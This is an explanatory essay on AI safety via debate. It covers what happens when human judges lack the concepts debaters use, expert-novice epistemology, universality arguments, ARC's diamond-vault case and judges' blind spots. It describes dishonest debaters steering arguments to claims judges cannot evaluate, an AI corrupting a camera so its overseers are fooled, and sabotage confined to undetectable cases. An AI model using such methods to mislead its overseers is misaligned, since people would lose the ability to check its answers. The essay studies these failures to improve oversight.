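Line 2 is false if taken literally, which shows how much a judge can miss in this way. The whole numbers have two operations, addition and multiplication. One forgetful functor keeps only the addition, and another keeps only the multiplication. Both turn structures with two operations into structures with one, but the results differ, because adding 0 leaves every number unchanged and multiplying by 0 does not.

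A mathematician would take line 2 to refer to the standard functor that turns a group into the set of its members, and line 3 to mean that any two left adjoints of the same functor are identical apart from the names of their parts. With these readings, line 4 is true in the same sense as line 3. This looseness is acceptable in a sketch, but a judge who has replaced the terms with nonsense words has no reason to ask for the qualifications.

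Bob's victory is also weak evidence about the proof as a whole. He wins because Alice located the first flaw in the wrong place. If the real flaw were in line 3 and neither debater had noticed it, the judge would still rule for him. A capable, honest Alice would have attacked line 3 from the start, and Bob would have had to defend it with simpler premises. The judge's ignorance of lines 1 to 3 therefore does no harm if somebody challenges every false premise and each challenge ends in an inference that the judge can check.

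Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy. They ask whether people are good at checking logical statements that contain words they don't understand, and whether a debater could use a statement that looks logical but has a hidden flaw.

A debater can hide a flaw by letting a word change its meaning between two lines. In an example from debates by Barnes and colleagues, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub.

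- If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill over.
- If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but no increase occurs.

The argument has the form "P, and if P then Q, so Q", which is valid as long as P means the same thing both times. A judge who checks only the form would accept it. Cross-examination helps, as it did with the overlapping ranges of primes, but the honest debater must first notice the ambiguity and then explain it in the little text that the judge can read. Barnes and colleagues call volume and displacement relatively simple ideas, and expect the problem to become much worse with complex and unfamiliar ones.

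### Premises that both debaters accept

In the functor debate, the judge relies on lines 1 to 3 because neither debater disputes them. Barnes and colleagues make this a general rule. They tell judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, so a judge may take a claim as true if both debaters accept it.

The assumption need not hold in every debate. The rule only has to make honesty the best strategy, which it does if an honest debater beats a dishonest one more often than not. The judge's decision when both debaters lie doesn't change which strategy is best. Barnes and colleagues add that they have not worked out what the assumption would mean for training AI systems in practice.

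Even if the assumption holds, Alice and Bob can be honest and still be wrong. They are often copies of the same model, so they have learned the same errors. Both could sincerely accept a false version of line 3.

Another problem is that a debater gains nothing from an objection that the judge won't accept. Barnes and colleagues' instructions reflect this by telling the judge to assume, when no objections remain in dispute, that there are no obvious further ones "that you would have probably accepted as valid". So Bob's silence is evidence about the premise only if the judge could have followed a good objection to it.

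Suppose 5% of premises are false. Bob objects to a premise if it is false and he can convince the judge that it is, and otherwise he stays silent. If he can convince the judge about 90% of the false premises, a premise he doesn't object to has about a 0.5% chance of being false. If the judge lacks the concept needed to follow any of his objections, Bob never objects, and the chance stays at 5%.

When both debaters accept a premise that the judge can't assess, the premise may be true, both debaters may wrongly believe it, or one of them may know it is false and see no point in saying so. The transcript can look the same in all three cases. A debater who objects could even lose if the judge finds the explanation confusing and sides with the opponent.

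### Checking a concept mechanically

In formal mathematics, every chain of premises ends in a list of axioms and definitions that mathematicians have written down in advance. A judge who can check single inferences can also check that a premise is on that list without understanding it. Barnes and colleagues were therefore fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics, and they chose physics puzzles to study fuzzier reasoning.

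This kind of checking is mechanical because it applies fixed rules to symbols, whatever the symbols mean. People do the same when they do long division without knowing why it works. The checking establishes that a theorem follows from the list, but not that the definitions on the list capture what the person asking had in mind. For instance, a proof that a program meets its written specification doesn't show that the specification describes a safe program.

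In the section of the debate paper titled "Is honesty actually the best policy?", Irving and colleagues write that sophisticated arguments "will depend on concepts that the judge cannot understand". If people can handle such a concept mechanically, the judge can verify that the debaters followed the procedure correctly. But people routinely reason with complex concepts that nobody can formalise, and Irving and colleagues consider it challenging to debate questions that involve them.

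A contract may contain both kinds of concept. Anyone with a calendar can check whether a tenant gave thirty days' notice. If the contract requires "reasonable notice" instead, no procedure settles whether ten days was enough. Lawyers answer by comparing the situation with cases they know, and they may disagree about which cases are relevant. Debaters can point out the relevant facts, but the judge still has to decide what is reasonable.

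Irving and colleagues write that their analogy with complexity theory suggests a sufficiently sophisticated judge could overcome these difficulties under simple conditions. They warn that this may not hold when AI systems need powerful but informal reasoning, or when people can't formalise their criteria for judging. Critics who now raise debate's dependence on the judge's concepts are therefore pointing to an assumption that its proposers stated in 2018. The paper offers no solution, but Irving and colleagues were optimistic that debates between human experts would teach them a great deal about the problem.

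### A novice watching two experts

Courts have long asked people to decide between experts whose fields they don't understand. Irving and colleagues think that knowing when legal arguments reach the truth would help in designing debates. Legal scholars and philosophers disagree about how well non-experts can decide between experts. Ribeiro's *No Need to Toss a Coin* describes sceptics who hold that non-experts can never reach a justified view on the merits of conflicting expert testimony, because they lack the basic capacity to judge it.

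The philosopher Alvin Goldman is more hopeful. In *Experts* (2001), he considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and has no opinion on the subject worth relying on. Goldman calls the experts' statements esoteric if they belong to the field of expertise and the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether they are true. The other statements, which he calls exoteric, lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to check them.

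A statement can be esoteric because the novice does not understand it, as with the claim that left adjoints are unique, or because the novice understands it but cannot assess it, as with the claim that a study should have adjusted for sleep. A definition can help the novice understand a statement, but the novice may still be unable to tell whether it is true.

Goldman then describes two ways in which an argument can justify a belief.

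- **Direct justification:** the novice has good reason to accept the premises and to think that they strongly support the conclusion.
- **Indirect justification:** the novice infers from the way the experts argue that one of them knows more, and is therefore more likely to be right.

Goldman thinks direct justification is hard for a novice to get, because many of the premises are esoteric and the experts usually also disagree about how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. The functor debate is unusually easy in this last respect because its final step is pure logic. In the dispute about sleep and exam marks, the judge can certify neither the premises nor the inference.

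To illustrate indirect justification, Goldman imagines an expert who answers every argument her opponent makes, while the opponent never answers hers. The novice can't tell whether her answers are correct, but the best explanation of her performance may be that she knows the subject better. Goldman uses this case against the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. A novice who doesn't share an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have reasons to think those reasons are good.

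The novice can also consider whether other experts agree, and what the experts' qualifications, interests and past successes are. On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published research on new cancer drugs. Studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies funded by drug companies. A reader who knows no pharmacology can use that difference.

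Past success is perhaps the best of these signs, according to Goldman, because a statement that only experts can evaluate now may become one that anyone can check later. In 2001, hardly anyone could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. Someone who keeps making correct predictions of this kind must have some special way of knowing, even if the novice has no idea what it is. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs keep working. Luck is an unlikely explanation when only a few of thousands of possible answers are right.

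### Replies to Goldman

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that people use these signs and that they filter out some bad experts, but he objects that applying them in the disputes that persist takes expertise. A polished debater with a poor case will outshine an expert who is not a skilled debater. Both sides in a long dispute can usually produce people with excellent qualifications, and each can accuse the other of having interests that bias its judgment.

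Even an expert's past success may be open to dispute. Experts still disagree about the costs and benefits of the COVID lockdowns, so nobody can use the lockdowns' results to decide which experts were right. Levy adds that if a record were easy to interpret, the dispute would already be over.

Levy compares novices who choose between experts with epistemic trespassers, philosophers' term for experts who judge questions outside their own field by assessing the evidence themselves. If trespassing experts are unreliable, novices can hardly be better. Levy concludes that people can use the signs only to extend trust from sources they already believe to new ones, so the signs help those who already trust good sources and mislead those who don't. He allows that deciding between two answers may take less expertise than finding one, since a novice can build on whatever the experts agree about. Debate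 also depends on it being easier to decide between answers than to find one.

Counting the experts who endorse a claim can also mislead. Goldman proves that another person's opinion adds weight only if that person is more likely to agree with the first expert when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose an expert endorses true claims four times as often as false ones. If a claim was as likely to be true as false beforehand, her endorsement makes it 80% likely to be true. If a second expert with the same record independently agrees, the probability rises to 94%. But if the second person repeats whatever the first says, it stays at 80%.

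Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. But the principle holds in the simple calculation above, which is the case that matters for a premise both debaters accept. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model and would share any mistake about the premise, their agreement is little more evidence for it than one opinion would be.

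Novices are worst off in fields where only an expert can recognise an expert. *Cognitive islands and runaway echo chambers* (2020) defines a cognitive island as a field where outsiders cannot test expertise and which is not connected to any field where they can. Car repair is not an island, since anyone can tell whether the engine starts. Statistics has few such tests, but it is not an island either, because it is connected to fields that have them, such as weather forecasting.

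### What signs of expertise can give a judge

Goldman's indirect argument does not carry over easily to debate between AI systems. It has the judge infer greater expertise from a better performance, and then truth from greater expertise. In self-play, however, Alice and Bob are the same model, so neither has greater expertise, better qualifications or a better record. Both are also trained to win, so the judge can't use a difference in interests to choose between them.

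If one copy still argues better than the other, the cause must be chance, the judge's leanings, or an easier side to defend. A judge can treat the better performance as evidence for the claim only if true claims are easier to defend before that judge. Debate is built on this assumption, so the performance can't also be evidence for it.

Training makes matters worse, because the debaters learn to produce whatever the judge rewards. Barnes and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson, which would encourage lazy and incorrect answers. If judges reward confident rebuttals, both sides will learn to give them, and confidence will no longer help the judge tell which side is right.

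Guerrero argues in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* that philosophers usually draw their conclusions about trusting what people say from cases such as a stranger giving directions, and that these conclusions may not apply when an expert's interests differ enough from the listener's to give some reason for doubt. Debate deliberately puts the judge in this situation and relies on the opponent to correct for it. But the opponent can only do so with objections the judge can follow.

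The debate procedure's track record is a more promising basis for trust than an individual debater's. Developers could hold debates now on questions whose answers will become clear later, then count how often the judges were right. This would give even a judge who doesn't understand the subject some reason to trust the verdicts. But good results might not carry over to questions whose answers never become clear.

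A good track record would also show only average accuracy. If a dishonest opponent can predict which leaf claims the judge will get wrong by relying on signs of expertise, it will steer the debate to those claims.

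## Whether enough small steps can replace a missing concept

Suppose a time traveller tells someone in 1800, "Today I played Fortnite." Fortnite is an online video game, and the listener has no concept of a video game, a computer or the internet. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, used this example in a 2022 essay on the limits of debate. In it, the traveller debates an equally well-informed opponent, and the person from 1800 judges who is right. Hobbhahn thought the judge would first have to accept that electricity, screens and computers exist. He also suspected that some concepts are too hard for some judges, however good the explanation.

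Rohin Shah replied that the judge doesn't have to understand all this, as long as some tree of claims justifies the traveller's statement and ends in things the judge already knows or can easily check. Shah guessed that the tree might contain 2¹⁰⁰⁰ claims, but a debate follows a single path through it, which is only about a thousand steps long if each claim splits in two. If the opponent denies that electricity exists, the debate might end with the claim that two balloons rubbed on hair repel each other slightly, which the judge can check by watching them.

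Hobbhahn objected that the traveller has to prove both that playing Fortnite is possible and that he played it. Shah answered that, under the usual rule of debate, the opponent must attack whichever claim looks weaker and can't switch to the other after losing.

Hobbhahn then asked whether it would matter if a judge could understand a concept only after a billion years. Shah thought it mattered a great deal, because if a person would reach the right answer after a billion years of thought, an exponentially large tree probably leads there too, and a debate could reach the same answer by a single path through that tree.

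This persuaded Hobbhahn, who added a note to his essay saying that he no longer held his objection in principle, though he still expected practical problems with anything that takes generations to explain. But Shah's argument depended on the judge being above the universality threshold, a supposed level of ability above which a reasoner can, with enough steps, work out anything another reasoner can. When Hobbhahn asked about teaching quantum physics to a dog, Shah thought even that might be possible in a billion years, if someone taught the dog language and logic first. He agreed, however, that debate with dogs as judges would fail, because dogs as they are now fall below the threshold. He allowed that people might fall below it too.

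If Shah is right, what looks like a conceptual limit is really a time limit, and debate is good at removing time limits. His argument needs four premises:

1. People are above the universality threshold.
2. For every true answer that matters, there is a tree of claims whose leaves the judge can evaluate.
3. The debaters can find enough of the tree to win with it.
4. The verdicts on the leaves settle the original question, as the judge understands it.

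### Are people above the threshold?

The best reason to believe in a threshold comes from computers. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil, a list of rules and unlimited paper can do the same, so a sufficiently patient person could carry out any calculation that an AI system does. The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people have crossed a similar threshold for explanations and can in principle understand anything that any other mind can.

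The philosopher Colin McGinn defended the opposite view in 1989. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't. McGinn saw no reason to think that people can grasp everything, and he believed that a real property explains how brains produce consciousness but that we are closed to it.

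Language might make humans an exception to McGinn's series. Unlike animals, people can write down a partial result and return to it, or ask a question they can't yet answer. They have also acquired many concepts that nobody had in 1800. But a list of such successes is weak evidence, because it can only include concepts that people were able to acquire.

Irving and colleagues (2018) described a different threshold, a level of performance at judging debates. Someone who could understand anything given a billion years might still side with a familiar falsehood after ten minutes. Experiments bear more directly on this second threshold. For instance, Carro, Mester and colleagues found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) that debate raised lay judges' accuracy on unfamiliar science and technology from 41.3% to 57.6%.

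Christiano tried to define universality precisely in *Towards formalizing universality*. He asks whether some kinds of reasoning work even though people fundamentally can't understand them. His definition compares a question-answering system *A*, such as a debate with a human judge, with some computation *C*, such as a trained network. We first ascribe beliefs to *C* in any reasonable way. For example, if *C* outputs 1 for the number 13, and would have output 0 had 13 not been prime, we can ascribe to it the belief that 13 is prime. *A* is universal if it is better informed than every *C*, given resources that grow with the complexity of *C*. Christiano would like *A* to need only slightly more power than *C*.

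To define "better informed", he brings in an observer who has to decide which of the two to trust:

𝔼[*X* | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[*X*] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Here *X* is any quantity with a bounded range, 𝔼¹ stands for *A*'s estimates, 𝔼² for *C*'s, and 𝔼 for the observer's. Φ is any simple fact about the two sets of estimates. The formula holds if the observer adopts *A*'s estimates whichever such facts the observer learns. If *A* puts the chance of rain at 30% and *C* puts it at 80%, the observer also puts it at 30%.

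Under this definition, universality depends on the observer. A debate is not universal for an observer who knows something the judge doesn't. Christiano writes that a debate he judged might be universal from his point of view, but one judged by Alice would not be unless he believed that she knew everything he knew. He hopes that a better definition would remove this dependence. He offers a definition and some reasons for hope, but does not prove that people meet the definition.

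### Does a suitable tree exist?

Shah's example of a suitable tree is chess, where even an amateur can see how a game between two perfect players ended. The rules of chess define the tree of possible games and classify the end of every branch as a win, a loss or a draw, but no rules define a tree for the claim that an economic policy is wise.

Shah's argument for the general case starts from what a person could understand after a billion years of study. But that person would no longer be the same judge, just as a dog that had learned language and logic would not be the dog that failed. The judges in the tree don't learn, so they could reproduce the long study only if each stage of it could be written down for a new person to read and add to. The debaters could then split the billion years of study in half, as they would any computation. Written notes can convey definitions and results, but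 they are much worse at conveying an experienced radiologist's skill at reading images.

Christiano accepts that splitting tasks loses some abilities, such as translation skill. In *Universality and security amplification*, he calls a person working within such a tree of subtasks an "impoverished overseer", who can answer only the billion or so most common questions. He doesn't claim to know whether enough copies of this overseer could form arbitrarily capable groups or would reach a limit.

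If the impoverished overseer is universal, a lookup table of human answers to simple questions could produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour, provided someone consulted it often enough. Christiano calls these questions a "core" for reasoning. If people are universal at all, some core must exist, because it could include every question a person can put into words in a lifetime. It seems to him that finding a small core requires a better understanding of intelligence. If amplification works well, he thought it was about equally likely to use a core that people understand or a messy one learned from human examples.

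Christiano acknowledges in *Towards formalizing universality* that limiting people to small questions for the sake of security may remove the abilities that make them universal. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected more generally that Christiano's answers tended to resolve one difficulty while apparently making others worse, and that he could see no single consistent set-up in which the whole scheme worked. The same objection applies to Shah's premises, because it is easier to believe that a suitable tree exists if it can be astronomically large, but a larger tree may be harder for the debaters to use.

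### Can the debaters find it?

Debaters don't have to write out the tree, just as strong chess players don't have to write out every possible game. They only need to find good next moves, and self-play has produced programs that do this extremely well. Hobbhahn came to accept during the exchange that a debater who attacks a falsehood has a further advantage. Hobbhahn had worried that if current physics were badly wrong and both debaters knew it, the liar could argue within familiar physics and sound far more plausible than an opponent who had to introduce a whole new theory. But the honest debater can begin by pointing out where the familiar theory contradicts itself or the evidence, and introduce the new one gradually. Shah agreed that the liar would still have the advantage if the debate were too short.

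Both came to think the question depends on Irving and colleagues' original claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That claim can be false even when a tree exists and the judge can evaluate every leaf. In the search for the factors of a 600-digit number, for example, neither debater can find the flawed branch. Prover-estimator debate can avoid this problem, but it needs a stable argument.

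Debaters also have to learn what the judge will accept. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that a winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it. Earlier proofs assume that the debaters know the judge. In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters know only a set of possible judges, and they learn about the real one from a single verdict after each debate. They never see the right answer. In some cases under this model, two opposed debaters can't learn to answer correctly at all, but two cooperating ones can after a fixed number of mistakes.

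Wrong verdicts do more damage in debate than in ordinary learning. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge gets *k* debates wrong, every learner's mistakes grow at least in proportion to *d* × *k*. Suppose *d* is 10 and the judge is wrong in 100 of 10,000 debates. A learner given the right answers directly, with 100 of them corrupted, could keep its mistakes to 100 plus a smaller term. In the debate problem, it would make on the order of 1,000. These are worst cases, and wrong verdicts may do less damage in real debates. Still, a judge who lacks a concept could easily be wrong in 1% of debates.

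### Checking a network one multiplication at a time

The threshold argument has an extreme version that avoids most of these difficulties. Running an AI system's neural network mostly means multiplying and adding numbers. Suppose the network performs a trillion multiplications to produce an answer. A person checking one every ten seconds would need more than 300,000 years, but two debaters using the halving method could narrow a dispute about the result to one multiplication in about forty rounds.

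This tree exists, and the debaters can find it by running the network. Its leaves are claims such as 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which require only arithmetic. If people can judge any network's work this way, it may seem that no concept is out of reach.

However, the judge has verified only what the network outputs. Two tiny networks show the difference. Each receives two measurements from an X-ray, a brightness of 0.6 and a blur of 0.5, multiplies each measurement by a fixed number called a weight, and adds the results. Each network outputs "tumour" if the sum is positive and "no tumour" otherwise.

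| Step | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness × weight | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2 |
| Blur × weight | 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Sum | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| Output | tumour | no tumour |

A judge can check every line for both networks and find no mistake. Both debates end with a correct verdict about the arithmetic, but the two outputs contradict each other, so one of them is wrong about the patient. Checking more arithmetic won't show which, because none of the multiplications is about tumours. A trillion multiplications would be harder to check, but the check would still show only that the outputs were computed correctly.

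To conclude from the output that the patient has a tumour, the judge needs another claim, such as that patients usually have a tumour when Network 1 outputs "tumour". This claim has different leaves. One might be whether a laboratory found cancer in an earlier patient's tissue, which a judge can read in the laboratory report. If the output matched the report in 970 of 1,000 earlier cases, the judge has a reason to believe it now without learning any radiology. But this reason comes from the network's record, so it would be just as strong if nobody had checked the multiplications. It also depends on the new case being like the earlier ones.

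It is even harder to establish whether an output is good. Suppose a network outputs "approve" for a city's building plan. The judge can confirm the network's arithmetic without discovering that the plan would flood a hundred homes. The verdict bears on whether to approve the plan only if some leaf concerns homes and water, or something else the judge cares about.

If the program simulated the judge thinking for a billion years, its output would be the judge's own considered opinion, which is a much better reason to accept it. But arithmetic can't establish that the simulation is accurate, because that is again a claim about the world.

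The Fortnite debate needs a link of this kind too. Balloons repel each other whether or not the traveller played Fortnite, so observing this decides the debate only because the opponent chose to deny electricity and accepted the rest of the argument. If the opponent instead accepts every later invention but denies that the traveller played *today*, the judge in 1800 can observe nothing that would settle the dispute, even with a billion years to think.

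*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on two error rates for each round of checking: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the human carries it out incorrectly. For a multiplication, the first is zero and the second is small, but someone has to measure both for the claim that an output of "tumour" means the patient has a tumour. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that an exchange can verify the right proposition while steering how the overseer interprets the evidence. After forty rounds of correct arithmetic, a judge might easily take "the network outputs 'tumour'" to mean "the patient has a tumour".

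### Linking the calculation to familiar facts

Christiano uses the term "bridging" hypothesis for a claim that relates a low-level calculation to familiar facts. His example is a program that simulates a room atom by atom. If two people are in the room, the simulation may contain a lot of information about them, but it has no variable for "person". An overseer would have to search for a rule that picks out the people from the atoms, and could test each candidate by how well it explained other known facts about the room. Christiano hopes that this search would not be much harder than finding the simulation, since a simulation that predicts facts about people must already contain part of the link between atoms and people.

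Christiano's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) takes its title from a much simpler world with the same gap. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on or off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Because the rule is only about cells, a judge could check every cell at every step without noticing that anything was moving.

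People have at least some idea of what the numbers in physics stand for. Christiano also describes a stranger procedure for forecasting whether the stock market will rise. It fills in a square table in which each row and column stands for an uncertain proposition, and each entry stands for the probability that its row's and column's propositions are both true. Logic limits the entries. For example, if propositions *i* and *j* together imply *k*, the entry for *i* and *j* can't be larger than the entry for *i* and *k*. Among the tables that satisfy such limits, the procedure picks the one with the largest determinant, a number calculated from all the entries, and uses the top left entry as its forecast.

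If the forecasts turn out to be good, a judge could confirm the calculation and count the successes but still not know what most of the rows stood for. Christiano can give an argument for why the table should tend to be accurate, but he doesn't think a universal reasoner could rely on finding it. Finding the argument might be much harder than finding the procedure, and an argument that people could follow might be much longer than the procedure. He also doubts that every good way of reasoning has a clear argument in its favour. Without such an argument, the overseer would have to work out what the rows mean from the procedure's success and from known facts that a proposed reading would explain. He is hopeful that a careful enough reasoner could do this, but he calls the discussion "pretty speculative" and says he worries most about opaque computations that "just work".

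### Knowledge that training finds more cheaply

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, described a case where the missing link would matter even if people are above the threshold. An AI system that guards a diamond in a vault includes a model that predicts what the vault's camera will show. The owners want a second part of the system, the reporter, to use everything the prediction model has learned to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. It might learn to translate what the prediction model has learned into human terms, or to give the answer that a person watching the video would give. Both kinds of reporter would give the same answers until someone fooled the camera.

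ARC considered using AI assistants to help people understand the vault better. It assumed, for the sake of argument, that debate, amplification or a similar method had made these assistants as honest and helpful as possible. People would then do science much faster than they do now and could label far more cases correctly.

Even so, ARC found a possible failure. The prediction model learns by gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, whereas scientists make changes that they understand. ARC saw no reason why the two processes should reach the same knowledge with the same effort. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, might take much less effort to train than a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does.

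In the vault example, the model might have learned something about transistors that people and their assistants would take far too long to discover. This knowledge lets the guarding system corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to everyone. The diamond disappears, but the camera still shows it, and the best account people can feasibly develop implies that it is still in the vault. A reporter that had learned to give people's best answer would be wrong, even though it had passed every test they could set.

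This case can arise even if people could eventually grasp the missing concept. ARC wanted a method that used only slightly more computation than training the unsafe system. Human-style inquiry may need far more, though it might succeed with unlimited time. ARC left open the possibility that groups of people doing science could learn anything that gradient descent can, but it didn't see how to show this.

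It also gave a reason for hope. Suppose aliens handed us the program that simulates our universe. Discovering its rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the code, we might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years. A judge in a debate would have a similar advantage, since the debaters could propose the match. ARC wasn't satisfied with this, because it wanted to explain how people would know that a proposed match was correct.

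One reader proposed requiring the prediction model to use concepts that people share. The reply was that a developer who ignored the requirement might get better predictions and outcompete everyone who obeyed it. The proposal could work in practice if the loss of accuracy was small and developers coordinated, but ARC was looking for a solution that didn't depend on this.

Shah has since described a similar gap in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which he wrote with others at Google DeepMind. The paper suggests that AI systems could work directly with high-quality representations of subjects that people don't grasp natively. It credits AlphaFold with an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. This is consistent with what Shah told Hobbhahn, because a large enough tree of claims might still justify each of AlphaFold's predictions. But nobody has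 produced such a tree for even one protein, and biologists trust the predictions largely because so many have matched laboratory measurements.

Lechner and colleagues think most of AI's advantage over people will be of this kind. They doubt that any computer, however intelligent, will efficiently solve the hardest instances of NP problems, let alone PSPACE problems. If a system seems to solve such problems, it has probably learned something about the instances that occur in nature. In that case, the judge mainly lacks what the system has learned. The PSPACE theorem does not show that a debate can supply this, because the theorem is about computing power.

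## What happens when a leaf claim cannot be evaluated

If small steps can't always supply a missing concept, some debates will end in a leaf claim that the judge doesn't understand. The judge still has to rule on it, because neither the algorithm that Irving and colleagues use as a judge nor the later human-judgement oracle has an option to abstain. Developers who see only the output can't tell a guess from an informed verdict.

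In their trial debates, Barnes and Christiano switched to asking judges which of two answers was better, because it is often unclear whether a sentence is true. For example, it is unclear whether "The King of France is bald" is false if France has no king. But a judge can always prefer one answer to the other without understanding either.

The danger is that a wrong result will look to the judge exactly like a right one. Buhl and colleagues admit in their safety case that they have no good way to tell where the judges' verdicts go wrong, so they assume the worst about every remaining error, including that the system may deliberately limit its sabotage to cases the judges can't catch. Their main protection is to run the system in an offline datacentre that the developers regularly reset, where a few errors should do limited damage.

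### A judge who knows her limits

Suppose Carol judges the debate about how many primes there are up to 16. She has memorised the primes up to 12 and knows that no even number above 2 is prime, but she doesn't know what makes a number prime. She can therefore classify every number except 13 and 15. The true count is six, but the result of the debate depends on how she handles a number she can't classify.

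| What Carol does at 13 or 15 | Alice falsely claims seven, and honest Bob leads the debate to 15 | Alice truthfully claims six, and dishonest Bob leads the debate to 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts what Alice says | Alice wins with a false count, so soundness fails | Alice wins with the true count |
| Rejects what Alice says | Bob wins against a false count | Bob wins against the true count, so completeness fails |
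| Says "cannot tell" | No answer | No answer |

If Carol accepts claims she can't check, Alice can also win with a count of five by denying that 13 is prime. If Carol rejects them, Alice can't win with any count, because Bob can always steer the debate to 13 or 15. In both cases the debate produces a winner, and only a "cannot tell" verdict would show that Carol couldn't check the deciding claim.

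If Carol tossed a coin, Alice would have an even chance of winning with seven. Irving and colleagues note that a Go player who is behind will start a large fight, because a wilder game offers some chance of winning. They expect debaters to do the same if only winning counts. They suggest the judge could instead award a score between −1 and 1, so that debaters would have no reason to take a gamble that lowers their average score. Carol could then give 0 when she can't tell. But a draw is better than a loss, so a lying Alice would still put her lie at 15. Barnes and colleagues list forcing a draw through delay or confusion among the dishonest strategies that worried them.

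Barnes and Christiano came across the completeness problem when they wrote out an honest argument about floating icebergs. It had more than twenty claims, although they had followed only one branch down to a leaf. They noted that the honest debater would probably lose if the judge ruled on the ninth claim, because they hadn't worked out which Wikipedia quotations could support it. The debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg.

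A judge may also understand a leaf claim but be unable to assess it precisely enough. In two other honest arguments, each with about thirty claims written out, the largest disagreement at a leaf was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, a requirement Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

### Steering towards the blind spot

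Leaf claims that a judge can't evaluate can decide many debates even if they are rare. Suppose one leaf claim in a thousand is such a blind spot, and the blind spots are scattered at random. Ten rounds of halving let a dishonest Bob reach any of 1,024 leaves. A leaf picked at random would be a blind spot in about one debate in a thousand, but if Bob picks the leaf and knows the judge's weaknesses, he can reach a blind spot in about 64% of debates. With twenty rounds and about a million leaves, he almost always can.

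Barnes and colleagues allowed for this in their trial debates. Their rules didn't specify who should choose the disputed claim for the next round, so to be cautious they let the dishonest debater choose.

A debater can exploit a judge's errors without knowing their cause, by trying out moves against the judge. Irving and colleagues showed this in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. One debater argued for the right digit and the other, the liar, for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, which they couldn't falsify. Both debaters were search programs that explored 10,000 continuations before each move. The liar tried all nine wrong digits for each image and won that image if any of them succeeded.

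The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, while the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. Debate helped a great deal, but it also changed which errors remained. The judge's mistakes with random pixels were spread fairly widely over the digits, while successful lies in the debates were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit, so an honest debater couldn't disprove an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have a line. The researchers could see this pattern because they knew the right answer for every image.

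Choosing the halves at random would protect an honest defender, because Bob could no longer steer the debate. In Carol's debate, he would reach 13 or 15 only one time in eight. But random choice would also hinder Bob when he is an honest challenger, since he has to steer the debate to Alice's lie.

### Rewarding an admission of ignorance

Irving and colleagues propose that the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Without the need to justify it, a debater could escape any question by saying that nobody can know. In the holiday debate, for example, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To rebut her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska can offset.

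The formal example is a debate of at most 100 moves about who wins a longer game. Alice says that the game will take too long to resolve. The debaters then play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. If he doesn't, she has shown that her ignorance was justified, and the judge only had to count the moves.

Alice can do something similar with Carol by saying that there are five, six or seven primes and that Carol can't narrow it down further. If Bob insists on six, Alice asks Carol whether 13 and 15 are prime, and Carol confirms that she can't tell. The debate gives a vaguer but true answer, and the developers can see which numbers Carol couldn't judge.

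Now suppose the judge is Dan, who has learned that a prime is 2 or any odd number that isn't a square. This rule is wrong, but it fails for only one of the sixteen numbers, 15, so Dan counts seven primes. When Alice claims seven, Bob can object that Dan isn't qualified to rule on 15. But Dan is as confident about 15 as he is about 11 or 13, so he rules for Alice.

Irving and colleagues concede this limit. If debaters admitted ignorance too often, everyone would notice that debate had become useless. But we may not notice when one debater should have admitted ignorance and the other couldn't win by pointing that out. Irving and colleagues consider honest ignorance acceptable, but warn that successful lies could be disastrous.

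### Who has to prove the claim

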